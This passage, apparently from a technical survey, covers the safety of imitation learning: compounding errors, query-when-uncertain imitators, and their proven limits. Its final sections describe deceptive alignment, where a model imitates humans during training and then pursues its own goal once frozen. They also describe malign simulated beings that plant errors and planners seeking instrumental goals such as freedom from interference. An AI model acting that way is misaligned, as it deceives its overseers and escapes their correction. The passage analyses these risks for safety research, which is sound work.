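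A "simple" imitator responds smoothly to the current situation alone, with either no randomness or the same randomness in every situation. The result holds for these imitators however developers use the recordings, even if they use them to infer the demonstrator's goals. It does not hold if developers know how the environment responds, or if the recordings spread widely enough around the usual path. When the environment is unstable on its own, errors can grow exponentially for every kind of imitator that learns only from ordinary recordings.

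*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that two common practices in robotics can prevent this growth without repeated queries to the demonstrator. In action chunking, the model chooses several actions at once and carries them out before observing the situation again. If the environment is stable on its own, earlier deviations can fade before the model reacts badly to them. In noise injection, developers slightly disturb the demonstrator's actions during some recordings, so that the log shows how the demonstrator recovers. This works even in an environment that is unstable on its own, provided the demonstrator keeps it stable. On a simulated humanoid, simple noise injection was more reliable than DAgger.

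Later work makes the benefits of chunking less certain. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that errors can grow as fast as 2 to the power of H without chunking. But a policy that acts at every step on delayed information reduces the growth just as much, so the benefit may not come from making fewer decisions. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tracked errors after they entered a chunked system. Clearly stable states were uncommon, and errors often grew. The paper recommends explicitly training policies to recover from errors instead of expecting recovery to emerge from standard imitation.

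These results mainly concern robots and vehicles, and they describe worst cases. The walking robot whose loss did not grow with task length also had continuous actions. A household that types at a keyboard avoids the problem of inexact matches.

### Mistakes that end the task for good

All these bounds assume that the task restarts. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a driving agent that gets a new car whenever it crashes, and the bounds do not apply to an agent with only one car.

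The end of an episode limits the damage a mistake can do. Without restarts, H counts every action the model ever takes. With ε = 0.001, the H²ε bound reaches H after 1,000 actions, so it allows the model to be wrong every time. The log-loss bound needs many independent episodes, but a household recorded continuously supplies only one, and the bound is useless at n = 1. DAgger has to let poor policies act repeatedly, which is harmless in the racing game that Ross and colleagues used as a test, but not when the policy controls a firm's only bank account.

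Hutter's theorem about frozen estimates doesn't require restarts, but it doesn't specify how long developers need to record. The episodic bounds do specify this, but only for tasks that can be restarted.

An irreversible mistake also undoes DAgger's advantage. Suppose the model deletes the only copy of the ledger early in an episode. The clerk cannot recover it, so u is close to H and the limit is close to 10 again. Developers who count disagreements instead of costs could miss this, because after the deletion the model might do exactly what the clerk would do without a ledger, and the episode would count as having one error.

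For irreversible failures, the important quantity is the chance that at least one happens. If one action in a thousand is wrong and one wrong action in a thousand is irreversible, the chance is one in a million per action. It rises to 0.01% over a hundred actions and about 9.5% over 100,000, whether one model takes them all or a thousand copies take a hundred each. Teaching the model to recover from its mistakes does not lower these probabilities, so developers have to make irreversible actions rarer. Cohen and colleagues try to do this by having the imitator hand uncertain choices back to the demonstrator, who must therefore remain available after deployment.

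## Tracking several hypotheses and asking the human when they disagree

An imitator that hands uncertain choices back to the demonstrator needs a rule for deciding which choices are uncertain. Cohen described one in the comments on his 2019 post. The program keeps the whole posterior instead of a single candidate. Before each action, it calculates the expected change in the posterior if the household chose the action. If this expected information gain is above a threshold, *g*, the program hands the choice to the household, which counts as a query, and then updates the posterior. Otherwise, the program draws an action from the Bayes mixture and leaves the posterior as it is.

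The expected gain is an average over the candidates:

expected information gain = Σ (posterior weight of π) × KL(π, mixture)

where the KL divergence compares the two sets of probabilities for the next action. If all the candidates agree that the household will toss a coin, the gain is zero and the program tosses one itself. No term in the sum is negative, so the true policy's term can't exceed the total. Whenever the program acts without a query, therefore,

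KL(true policy, mixture) < *g* ÷ (posterior weight of the true policy)

This limit is weak when the true policy has little weight. Suppose its weight is one in a million, and it refuses a payment that every other candidate approves. The expected gain is about 0.000015, so with *g* at 0.001 the program approves the payment without asking the human.

### What the household remembers

Wei Dai also noticed that the program may run much faster than human thought, so it takes most of its actions while nobody in the household is watching. A person who steps in to continue half-written software must first work out what the program was trying to write. Cohen thought the person could search for the original instructions, read the comments in the code and review the last hundred or so actions. But an accurate model of such people includes their ignorance, so Wei Dai concluded that even a perfect imitator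 would behave like a programmer with amnesia who relies on notes. Cohen agreed and took learning new skills from a textbook off his list of tasks.

If the household chooses one action in a thousand, a candidate policy might assume that the household has about a one in a thousand chance of remembering the previous action. This is wrong just after a query, because people remember the steps at which they stepped in. Wei Dai suggested giving the candidates a marker that shows whether the household chose the last action, and Cohen replied that the candidates might as well have the whole record of who chose what.

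### Using the lowest probability

Cohen and colleagues later replaced the average with a more cautious rule. At each step, their imitator does the following:

1. It updates the posterior, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It ranks the candidates by posterior weight. It keeps a candidate whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it.
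3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept candidate gives, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, it queries the demonstrator.

In symbols, θ = 1 − Σ min π(a | h), where the sum is over actions and the minimum is over the kept candidates.

The earlier example had three candidate policies for the clerk, which approved 90%, 70% and 50% of requests. After ten decisions, their posterior weights were 0.76, 0.15 and 0.09.

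| α | Kept candidates | Imitator approves | Imitator refuses | Imitator queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 90%, 70% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 90%, 70%, 50% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With α at 0.5, the imitator follows the MAP estimate and never asks. With a smaller α, it keeps more candidates and asks more often. The rule also deals with Wei Dai's worry about contradictory answers. If two kept candidates are each certain of a different answer, each answer's lowest probability across the candidates is zero, so the imitator asks.

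Suppose the true policy is among those kept. The imitator's own probability of an action is then never higher than the demonstrator's. Adding the actions that the demonstrator chooses in answer to queries gives

P(action with the imitator running) ≤ (1 + θ) × P(action with the demonstrator acting)

If the clerk really approves 70% of requests and α is 0.1, the total chance of approval is 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.84, which equals this limit. An action the demonstrator would never take has a probability of zero.

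### Guarantees on the truth, the queries and rare events

The inequality is useful only while the true policy stays in the kept set. Assuming realizability, Cohen and colleagues prove that

P(the true policy is kept at every step) ≥ 1 − α/*w*

The true policy has at most an α/*w* chance of ever leaving the kept set. It can leave only if its posterior weight falls below α, which means that the inverse of that weight rises above 1/α. Because the inverse is positive, starts at 1/*w* and never rises on average, it has at most an α/*w* chance of ever getting that high. Developers should therefore set α a few orders of magnitude below *w*. This requires estimating *w*, and Cohen and colleagues say they can't offer general guidance on how to do that.

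A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* described how the imitator can fail if α is too large. Suppose there are ten billion equally weighted candidates and α is 1 in 10,000. The imitator then keeps an arbitrary 10,000 candidates, and the chance that the true policy is among them is only one in a million. If every false candidate copies the demonstrator until the same moment and then kills the demonstrator, the kept candidates agree, so the imitator doesn't ask. Later queries get no answer, so the imitator learns that the demonstrator's policy is to do nothing. With α at 10⁻¹¹, the imitator would have kept all the candidates and asked in time.

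The theorem on queries is

expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ A × (24/*w* + 12) ÷ α³

where A is the number of possible actions. The sum is finite, so queries must become less frequent, but they need not stop. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would add up to only about 2.6, yet the imitator would have asked about 2,000 times by the millionth step and would go on asking forever. The cube appears because the proof limits the squared disagreement among the kept candidates at the steps where the demonstrator answers, and those steps occur with probability θ.

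The theorem on rare events concerns any event B in the first t steps. Let *p* be its probability with the demonstrator acting throughout, and let *s* be the right-hand side of the theorem on queries. Then

P(B happens and the true policy is always kept, with the imitator running) ≤ t²*s* ÷ L³

L = ln(t²*s* ÷ 27*p*) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²*s* ÷ *p*)^⅓ ÷ 3)

The limit goes to zero as *p* does, but very slowly. Once *p* is extremely small, squaring it roughly doubles L and so divides the limit by only about eight. The excess can grow by a factor of up to 1 + θ at every step, and the theorem on queries limits θ only on average. Querying might go on much longer than usual when a rare event occurs.

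This theorem also requires what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, which means that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to the record of who chose which action. A household breaks this condition if its members remember the steps they chose themselves and act differently as a result. The marker that Wei Dai suggested in 2019 lets candidate policies depend on the record in this way. The theorems on queries and on keeping the true policy still apply to such a household, but the theorem on rare events does not.

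### A travel agency with three clients

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a small simulation of a luxury travel agency. At each step, client 1 requests a restaurant for the night with probability 1/4, and clients 2 and 3 each do so with probability 1/16. Otherwise nothing happens. The demonstrator, who has a sense of the clients' tastes, answers each request by telling a colleague, yes or no, whether the restaurant should have each of four features: plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a photogenic look. Because clients like variety, the demonstrator says "yes" to each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the feature.

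A candidate policy is a list of twelve such probabilities, four for each client, which makes 3¹², or 531,441, candidates. The demonstrator can give any of the 16 combinations of four yes-or-no instructions or do nothing, so there are 17 possible actions. Clients quit if the recommendations they receive look wrong, meaning that another list of probabilities explains those recommendations more than 100 times as well as the client's own. A client who insists on a Michelin star quits the first time a recommended restaurant lacks one.

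With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator ran 20 times for 32,768 steps each. It made about 487 queries per run, and no client quit. Since clients ask for something at about three steps in eight, the imitator handled roughly 96% of the requests alone. In the one run described in detail, at step 1,000, the kept candidates assigned probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 to one answer for client 2, so the imitator gave that answer with probability 0.11, the lowest of these.

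If all the candidates have equal prior weights, the theorems give these figures for the same setting:

| Quantity | Limit from the theorems | What is known without them |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ever dropping the true policy | about 5 × 10⁻⁹ | |
| Sum of cubed query probabilities | about 2 × 10⁵⁰ | at most 32,768 in one run |
| Chance of a bad event | above 1 unless *p* is below about e to the power of −6 × 10¹⁹ | never above 1 |

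The first guarantee is excellent, but the other two are too weak to be useful for a run of this length. Even without a guarantee, a sum of 32,768 probabilities can't exceed 32,768, and the average sum of their cubes can't exceed the average number of queries, about 487. The upper limit on the probability of a bad event falls below 1 only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is at most one in a number with about 27 billion billion digits.

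This gap exists partly because the travel agency example is easy, since each answer is evidence about thousands of candidates at once. In the case Christiano raised, each false hypothesis fails on a different day, so an imitator with 531,441 equally weighted candidates would need about 531,440 queries, far more than the agency needs. No theorem that uses only *w* can therefore bring the limit below about 531,440.

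The rest of the gap, from about 5 × 10⁵ to 2 × 10⁵⁰, must come from the proof, the rule or the chosen α. Since α must be below *w*, the limit grows at least as fast as 1/*w*⁴. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and don't know whether it can be improved. Christiano had asked whether the imitator could keep the chance of a catastrophe only slightly above the demonstrator's. Cohen had not proved this, but was 75% confident that the proof technique was at fault, not the algorithm.

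The simulation is weak evidence in other ways too. The true policy is among the candidates by construction, and the requests arrive at random regardless of what the imitator does, so its actions never lead it into unfamiliar situations. But the simulation shows that the rule can work well where the theorem gives no useful limit on the number of queries.

### Queries and harmful hypotheses

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano mainly objected that the number of queries may grow in proportion to 1/*w*. Cohen agreed that no better result was possible in Christiano's example, and that his own proven limit was worse. But he expected most false hypotheses to fail early, as he did with the MAP estimate. Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest recording the demonstrator continuously at the start, and using the true policy's weight when the recording ends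 as the new *w*.

The remaining hypotheses match the household very well until they can do harm. Cohen argued that their weight matters less than it seems. A harmful hypothesis with a thousand times the true policy's weight still takes only one query to catch, provided the true policy is in the kept set. Catching many such hypotheses takes more queries when they fail at different times.

Cohen expected many harmful hypotheses to fail at the same moment, because some moments offer a much better chance to do damage than others. One query then eliminates every hypothesis that gives the wrong answer at that moment. Spreading the failures out would exhaust the developers' patience sooner, but no single hypothesis benefits from helping to do that. Christiano replied that a moment chosen by many hypotheses is a poor choice, because the imitator will almost certainly ask the human then. If developers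 will answer only a billion queries and there are two billion competent harmful hypotheses, at least one of the two billion best opportunities must have at most a 50% chance of prompting a query.

Cohen objected that the imitator doesn't have to guess in advance when to query. It asks whenever a kept candidate disagrees, so a harmful hypothesis succeeds only if the developers give up and raise α. He also judged the query burden by the long-run share of steps that need a query, not by the total number of queries. This seems a good answer on safety, but it doesn't reduce that total. With 2¹⁰⁰ harmful hypotheses, a number Christiano took seriously, the queries could continue for as long as anyone runs the system.

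Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule for asking the human less often. It assumes that there are two possible actions, 0 and 1, and that each hypothesis predicts one of them at every step. The developers know that the harmful hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most *m*. They discard every hypothesis whose weight is below the minimum the true policy could have, which we take to be *w* for simplicity. At each step, let p₀ and p₁ be the total prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and 1.

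- If p₀ > p₁ + *m*, or if p₁ = 0, take action 0.
- If p₁ > p₀ + *m*, or if p₀ = 0, take action 1.
- Otherwise, query.

When one side leads by more than *m*, it would still lead without the harmful hypotheses. If no hypotheses are left on the other side, the true policy must agree with the action. The imitator therefore asks only when the harmful hypotheses might decide the result.

At first, a query means that the two sides are almost equal, so the answer eliminates about half of the surviving weight. After roughly log₂(1/*m*) queries, the surviving weight is down to about *m*. From then on, each query eliminates at least one hypothesis, and none weighs less than *w*, so there can be only about *m*/*w* more. In total,

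number of queries ≈ log₂(1/*m*) + *m*/*w*

For example, if *m* is one in a million and *w* is one in a hundred million, this comes to about 120 queries, whereas a limit of 1/*w* would allow a hundred million.

Christiano agreed that this settled the question for people who never vary. For people who do, he expected the number of queries to grow with the square of *m*/*w*, to around 10,000 in the example, because a harmful hypothesis could shift the probabilities slightly instead of making one plain mistake. Cohen was a little less sure that the result would carry over, since probabilities that shrink towards zero can still add up to infinity. Kosoy acknowledged a gap in her assumptions. A series of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a harmless hypothesis, so she would have preferred a proof that mixing harmless hypotheses is safe.

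None of this helps if *m*/*w* is enormous, and Christiano thought there was a significant probability that it is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Whether harmful hypotheses would have that much prior weight is a separate question that neither query rule settles.

### The cost of asking and of running many candidates

Christiano also pointed out that efficient learning methods tend to run one hypothesis most of the time, and that Kosoy's rule would multiply the compute needed to run the model by about *m*/*w*. Cohen and colleagues' rule can keep up to 1/α candidates. If *w* is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and α is a thousand times smaller, it could have to evaluate about 10³³ policies before each action.

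Kosoy thought a good algorithm could track the few plausible hypotheses without running them all. Developers might train several neural networks from different random starting points and query the demonstrator when the networks disagree. Evan Hubinger doubted that the networks would differ enough, because networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, perhaps more so as they get larger. If they all make the same mistake, they won't disagree, so the developers won't query the demonstrator. Another commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* made a similar objection, and Cohen conceded it, saying he claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

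Answering queries also takes people's time. Suppose each action takes a hundredth of a second, one action in a thousand needs a query, and a person takes a minute to answer. The imitator then works for 10 seconds between queries and waits 60 seconds for each answer. A thousand such copies would keep about 860 people busy. Sharing each answer among all the copies would help, but only when they face similar questions.

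Christiano asked whether waiting is safe. Many systems might meet the same unfamiliar event and all stop at once, with far more questions than people could answer. Waiting is also an action that can be dangerous, as when a car stops in the middle of a motorway to ask for help. Cohen and colleagues' mathematical model leaves out the effects of waiting, because the next observation arrives only after somebody has chosen an action. Kosoy suggested avoiding the problem by starting with one AI project that would work out how to organise the others, instead of putting trillions of robots under human oversight from the start. This makes a simultaneous halt less likely at first, but gives up most of the labour that Cohen wanted in 2019.

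### Other rules for selective querying

Researchers had previously tried selective querying only in tasks that restart. According to Cohen and colleagues, Kshitij Judah and others showed in 2014 how to reduce the number of answers needed for an episode of H actions with error rate ε from the order of H³/ε to the order of H × log(H³/ε). With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, and ignoring constant factors, this reduces the number from a billion to about 2,000. The reduction assumes a nearly deterministic demonstrator.

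Several variants of DAgger also ask selectively. SafeDAgger (2017) trains a second model to predict the imitator's errors and asks when the predicted error is above a threshold. EnsembleDAgger (2019) hands control to the demonstrator when a group of imitators disagree enough, or when the proposed action is too far from the demonstrator's. LazyDAgger (2021) interrupts the demonstrator less often. Once it has asked for help, it keeps the demonstrator in charge until the predicted error falls below a second, lower threshold, which means the demonstrator answers more queries in total.

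Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023), prove limits on the number of queries to an expert whose answers are noisy. Their basic algorithm, SAGE, runs a single predictor. For each new situation, it calculates how far the predictor could differ from any other candidate that fits the earlier answers about equally well. It queries the expert if that difference could change which action looks most likely.

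If the best action always leads the next best by a fixed margin, the number of queries is at most of the order of

E × log(number of candidates) ÷ margin²

where E is the eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest series of situations in which, each time, some candidate can still differ noticeably from the truth after nearly matching it in all the earlier situations. In the travel agency, E would be 3, because there are only three clients to disagree about. In Christiano's example, E is one less than the number of candidates, so the limit again grows with 1/*w*. Sekhari and colleagues also prove that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case. This suggests that the number of candidates is a poor guide to how many queries an imitator will need, and that developers should ask how many separate surprises the candidates could still produce.

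SAGE's guarantees differ from those of Cohen and colleagues because SAGE is designed to match the expert's most likely action, not how often the expert takes each action. It also acts on its own prediction before it queries the expert, so the answer improves later predictions but comes too late to prevent a disastrous action at that step.

Sekhari and colleagues extend the method to tasks with several steps, under the name RAVIOLI. They show that when the expert is noisy, the number of recordings needed to learn from recordings alone can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the length of the task. This could happen, for example, with an expert who slips on 20% of steps. Such an expert gets through a hundred steps without a slip about once in five billion attempts, so the log would almost never show what a flawless performance leads to. This result is consistent with the finding that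 consulting a demonstrator gives no general advantage, because that finding assumed a deterministic demonstrator.

### What freezing gives up and what it saves

Freezing a MAP estimate avoids most of these problems. The computer runs one candidate, nobody has to stay on call, and a thousand copies need no more supervision than one. The memory problem is also smaller because the household chose every recorded action and saw everything that led up to it.

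In the travel agency, freezing the model would do very little harm if the developers waited long enough. At step 1,000 of the run described in detail, the posterior still gave a 20% chance that the MAP estimate was wrong about how often client 3 wanted vegetarian dishes. A model frozen then, with the wrong rate, would probably have lost client 3 within a few dozen more recommendations. If the demonstrator had instead answered every request from the start, they would have taken about 1,300 steps to give as many answers as the imitator asked for in an average run. By a rough calculation, the MAP estimate would then have about a 99% chance of being exactly right.

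The MAP estimate and the querying imitator differ when something new happens. Suppose a fourth client arrives after the freeze, with four unknown probabilities, and the candidates already include all 81 possible lists of these probabilities, equally weighted. The log contains no evidence about this client, so a MAP estimate has a 1 in 81 chance of having the right list. The querying imitator keeps all 81 lists. Any answer containing a "no" is impossible under at least one list, and the lowest probability that any list gives to four "yes" answers is 1/81. The imitator therefore asks the demonstrator with probability 80/81, and asks less as it learns the client's tastes.

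As an option in between, Cohen suggested in 2019 that the program could update its posterior less and less often and spend more of its computing power running copies of the best candidate so far. Developers could also freeze the whole kept set and have the model stop, or call a person, whenever it would have made a query. As long as the set includes the true policy, the frozen model would never be more likely than the demonstrator to take any given action. But since it would learn nothing from the answers, it would still need help with 80 of every 81 requests from the fourth client years later. If the developers also removed the queries and scaled up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, the model would answer "yes" four times to every request from that client.

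## Arguments that an accurate imitator could still be dangerous

A model can closely match a household's behaviour across the whole log and still one day do something that no member of the household would do. Cohen and Hutter (*AI Magazine*, November 2025) think it very unlikely that a model would cause human extinction in this way, because it would be a very poor imitation of a human and easy to tell apart from one, and training pushes imitators towards being indistinguishable from humans. They conclude that anyone who predicts extinction from an advanced imitator has to defend every step of the scenario with great care.

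Cohen and Hutter rebut six stories in which a model predicts people well for a time and then acts in a way that no person would. They rewrote all six, and note that none had been peer reviewed. Matthew Barnett and Wei Dai raised a different problem, that people themselves might do terrible things if they had enough power.

### Planning without human limits

David Krueger argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that even an ordinary learning algorithm could produce a dangerous imitator. People plan, so a flexible model that favours simplicity and trains on their decisions should learn to approximate their planning well, though probably not exactly. A person may look only a certain distance ahead, or stop caring about further gains once they have enough, and the model may learn a version of planning without these limits. That version would probably have instrumental goals,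 which are goals useful for almost any purpose, such as money or freedom from interference.

A mesa-optimizer is a planner that arises inside a trained model. Krueger thought imitation was especially likely to produce one. He also thought this might not matter, because a slightly wrong copy could be harmless and developers could choose models that are unable to plan. He was very uncertain how significant the problem is.

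Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument is that "do this as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "do this as a human would". Under a length prior, the simpler rule starts with more weight, because each human limitation takes extra bits to describe. Cohen had replied to Krueger in 2019 that the data would eliminate the simpler rule immediately, because a planner that takes over the world whenever this helps would have started doing so in the log, and the people in the log did not.

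Cohen and Hutter also consider the case where people happened to act optimally in a few recorded contexts. They reply that a learner has to fit the whole log, and that a model in which people act optimally in contexts A, B and C but like people everywhere else is more complicated than one in which they act like people throughout. Developers couldn't avoid this by recording only optimal actions, because people generally can't recognise them.

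These replies work best against the most dangerous planners. If gaining control helps with nearly every goal, a planner without limits would behave strangely on nearly every day of the log. A planner only slightly more far-sighted than the household would differ from it less often. Suppose a program saves 20 bits by leaving out the household's one-month horizon, but loses about 3.2 bits on each recorded decision that depends on that horizon. Its losses exceed the saving at the seventh such decision, as they did for the program that omitted the clerk's once-a-year refusal. If one in a thousand recorded decisions depends on the horizon, this takes roughly 7,000 actions.

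That isn't long for people who type all day. But if the horizon affects only decisions that the household never faces, such as whether to copy oneself onto more computers, no amount of recording will correct the mistake.

One commenter on *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* proposed handling such cases with a discriminator, a second program that tries to tell the imitator's actions from the human's. If the person could take over the AI laboratory by force but never does, a discriminator wouldn't have to be very clever to infer that they probably wouldn't do it in a new situation either. To detect subtler takeovers, it would need access to the imitator's internal states. The commenter argued that noticing a malicious plan is no harder than devising it, so a discriminator at least as capable as the imitator could notice one. Krueger was worried about imitators that people might actually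 build in the coming decades, and did not expect anyone to have such an idealised discriminator by the time it was needed.

Even if a dangerous imitator would be easy to distinguish from a human, the difference protects people only if something detects it before the model acts. Log loss on recorded actions can't detect a difference that appears only in situations missing from the log.

### Freezing a model that has only half learned to plan

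Krueger called Cohen's reply a very good argument, but was still deciding how decisive it was. He had doubts because Cohen had in mind a Bayesian predictor, which weighs every hypothesis against all the data, whereas he was thinking of a neural network. He pictured a network's training as a series of "aha" moments, when it finds a very general explanation of the data, mixed with something more like memorising the cases that don't fit. A network might therefore learn to plan before it learns that people plan over short spans, with rules of thumb and restrictions. It would be dangerous during the period in between, when it plans but not yet as a human does.

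During training, an imitator may pass through a stage in which it combines a general habit of planning with memorised exceptions. This does no harm while the network is only predicting a finished log, because nobody carries out its choices. It could become dangerous if developers freeze the network at this stage. The exceptions would make the frozen model look human in situations like the recorded ones, but in new situations, where it had memorised nothing, its choices would come from the general planning. Freezing would also stop the learning that could have taken the network past this stage.

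Developers might not notice that they had stopped training too early. In the example of the one-month horizon, the missing limit adds 3.2 bits of log loss on one action in a thousand, which raises the average by about 0.003 bits per action. A developer who freezes the model when the graph of average loss looks flat could easily miss that difference.

Nobody has shown that such windows occur for planning, and there is a reason to doubt the most dangerous version. "Choose the best plan" is a short instruction, but following it takes a lot of computation. Training only on human decisions doesn't reward a network for planning better than humans do, so the network is more likely to learn human-quality planning with the wrong limits than superhuman planning. Krueger did expect superhuman planning, arguing that it is simpler under most reasonable priors, but this seems to confuse how long a rule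 is with how hard it is to carry out.

Cohen and Hutter consider a related idea, which they do not attribute to Krueger, that a messy real system might settle on the wrong explanation even when a small edit would correct it. They answer that machine learning scores each explanation by its own fit to the data, and that an advanced algorithm will probably make the edit. This reply depends heavily on the algorithm being good enough and training for long enough, but developers who freeze a model have to choose when to do so before they know whether it has made the edit.

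Evan Hubinger made a similar point about Cohen's theorems in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He first objected that the theorems assume the problem away by treating the model as a perfect Bayesian. Another commenter pointed out that the theorems treat the training process, not the model, as Bayesian, and that a Bayesian process can still select a harmful model. Hubinger accepted this, but thought most of the danger comes from how gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating. Krueger's window is a clear example, since a Bayesian learner would have considered the correct planner from the start.

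### Simulated beings that plant errors

In 2016, Paul Christiano made an argument about Solomonoff induction, in which a learner applies the length prior to every program. The argument would apply even to a perfect Bayesian. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano thinks it is possibly, but not probably, correct about the advanced systems people will end up building.

Some very short programs compute an entire universe, because a few simple laws can produce great complexity. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains that such a program must also specify an output channel, a rule for reading predictions off the simulated universe. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, the channel might be one cell sampled at a particular frequency. If intelligent beings evolve in the simulated universe and gradually gain control of it, they may also control the part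 that the channel reads.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* quotes Christiano on how beings inside a program would manipulate the universal prior. They would look across universes for places where someone relies on this prior to make important decisions, then output the data found in those places, in proportion to how much each place matters to them. One such place might be a computer fitting a policy to a household's log. The program containing the beings would predict the household correctly for years and gain posterior weight. Then, when it best served the beings, the program would output a wrong action, perhaps one that led people to build an AI that worked for the beings.

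Bayes' rule gives no reason to favour a harmless program that fits the log equally well over this one until the wrong action, unless the harmless program is shorter. Christiano thinks this program could be the shorter one because it may need fewer bits to specify a location. A program that simulates our universe must also specify where in it to find the household's keyboard, which takes about 100 bits if there are 10³⁰ possible places. Beings who care only about places where important predictions happen have a much shorter list. If the list has a million entries, picking one takes about 20 bits.

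Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings are unnecessary. A program could pick from the short list directly, without simulating a universe in which beings evolve, take an interest in the list and decide to broadcast from it. This direct program saves as many bits in specifying the location, and it contains no beings who want to introduce an error. Cohen and Hutter add that if the program with the beings were simpler, we should also believe that such beings are producing everything we have ever seen.

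The second point is weaker than it looks. Vanessa Kosoy made a similar argument, that if harmful programs greatly outweighed the true one, we would almost certainly be living in a harmful simulation already. She later withdrew it. Most people's observations don't need a harmful program to explain them, but a learner whose predictions drive important decisions is in an unusual position, and she came to agree with Christiano that a harmful program can be a very good explanation of how it got there.

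### Counting the bits

Cohen had made a longer case in *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021). He described each program as a Turing machine, a simple computer that stores symbols on tapes. It computes the simulated universe on its work tapes and writes predictions on a separate output tape, which it can never read. The beings in that universe therefore can't learn what their program has output, or how to influence it, from anything that happens there. In one small example, they would face 3⁸⁰ (about 10³⁸) equally likely output rules. They would also expect somebody to run their universe only as long as its predictions were right, so they would see a deliberate error as suicidal.

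Christiano answered that the beings only have to make their data a likelier output than the recording from one ordinary camera on Earth, which nobody designed to be read this way. They don't have to find the right rule. They could try many channels at once, for instance by arranging matter in star-sized clumps or building a quadrillion cameras. He also thought they could gamble by attempting the project with a probability of 1%, which would add only about 7 bits to the description of their program.

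Cohen didn't think rational beings would behave like this, but he offered rough estimates of what each part of the story would cost.

| What the program has to specify | Cohen's estimate in bits | His range |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent planners emerge | 18 | 10 to 50 |
| The program has output nothing before they act | 18 | 10 to 30 |
| They guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18 to 150 |
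| They decide to output data from important places | 15 | 8 to 35 |
| They decide to plant an error | 5 | 1 to 12 |
| Total with the beings | 96 | |
| A program that picks important places directly | 30 | 18 to 100 |

A 66-bit difference would make the harmful programs about 7 × 10¹⁹ times less probable than the direct one. But Cohen was only 50% confident that, after an hour of thinking and writing, his own estimates would fall within the ranges he gave.

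Christiano objected to the comparison. He suggested replacing the first three rows with a program that scans possible worlds for a pattern that planners could create on purpose. He thought it extremely likely that such a pattern is easier to specify than "a place where somebody makes an important prediction". If it takes 20 bits and the last two rows are unchanged, the harmful program totals 40 bits, and the direct program is still about a thousand times more probable. But Christiano also thought that most beings who created such a pattern would do so to influence predictions, which would largely remove the fourth row. The total is then about 25 bits, and the harmful program is about 32 times more probable than the direct one.

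The answer therefore depends on a few dozen bits, which nobody knows how to measure. Cohen and Hutter show that the beings are an extra step, but they don't show that this step adds more bits than it saves.

More generally, Cohen was optimistic because he guessed that the honest part of a harmful program would be shorter than the whole program. Christiano replied that a part can also be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a much longer program and then run it. If people are compressible in this way, the shortest program that predicts them will generate a model of them that is longer than the program itself.

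Cohen also asked whether the argument proves too much. If a harmful program can beat the true one, by the same reasoning a second harmful program should beat the first, and so on. Christiano thought this didn't follow, because the first harmful program wins by replacing a bad prior with a better one, which leaves no similar improvement to make.

Kosoy suggested repairing the prior so that it weights physical laws by how short they are and output channels by how easy they are to compute. A long description of where to find the keyboard would then barely lower a harmless program's weight, and the beings' short list would give them no advantage. Christiano was scared of this approach because an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. Kosoy was more optimistic and thought many flaws would affect the attackers' programs and the true program about equally.

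It is doubtful how much of this applies to systems that anyone can run. As Sterkenburg notes in *Solomonoff induction* (2026), researchers regularly suggest that the method might help explain deep learning. But a neural network does too little computation before each action to simulate a universe in which life evolves. Even a mild penalty on running time would matter. Under the speed prior that Filan and colleagues proposed, a program that took 2²⁰⁰ steps to simulate a universe would lose 200 bits, more than twice the total in Cohen's table. A harmless program that simulated our own universe would lose a comparable amount, so both would probably be outweighed by programs that model people's behaviour more directly.

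Sterkenburg also argues that there is no universal prior. A program's length depends on the programming language, so the beings would have to guess which language the developers had chosen. Christiano allowed for this in his story, where the beings simulate astronomical numbers of civilisations to learn which languages they use, and find that perhaps one in a million uses something like Turing machines.

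Christiano's argument is therefore mainly a problem for the proofs. The theorems about MAP estimates and query rules are most general when the candidates include every program, and those programs could include simulated beings. The argument gives much less reason to expect such beings in a trained network.

### A planner that waits for the freeze

A harmful model could also predict perfectly because it has the goal of passing its training. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019 as deceptive alignment. Cohen and Hutter point out that the original examples involve reinforcement learning, so they are rebutting a version of the argument adapted to imitation. Hubinger maintains that the argument applies to any kind of machine learning.

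The adapted argument compares two neural networks. The first reads the situation, simulates what a person might do and outputs the resulting probabilities. The second contains a planner with some goal of its own, which has three beliefs:

- It is part of a program running on a machine on Earth.
- During training, its parameters change to make human actions more probable.
- After deployment, its outputs will affect the world.

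The planner outputs human actions throughout training to keep changes to its parameters as small as possible, then pursues its own goal afterwards. Both networks fit the log equally well. Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that training might produce the planner.

Freezing matters more to this argument than to the others. The planner behaves well to keep its parameters from being changed, and it loses that reason once they are frozen. If it can tell when the freeze has happened, it would stop imitating then.

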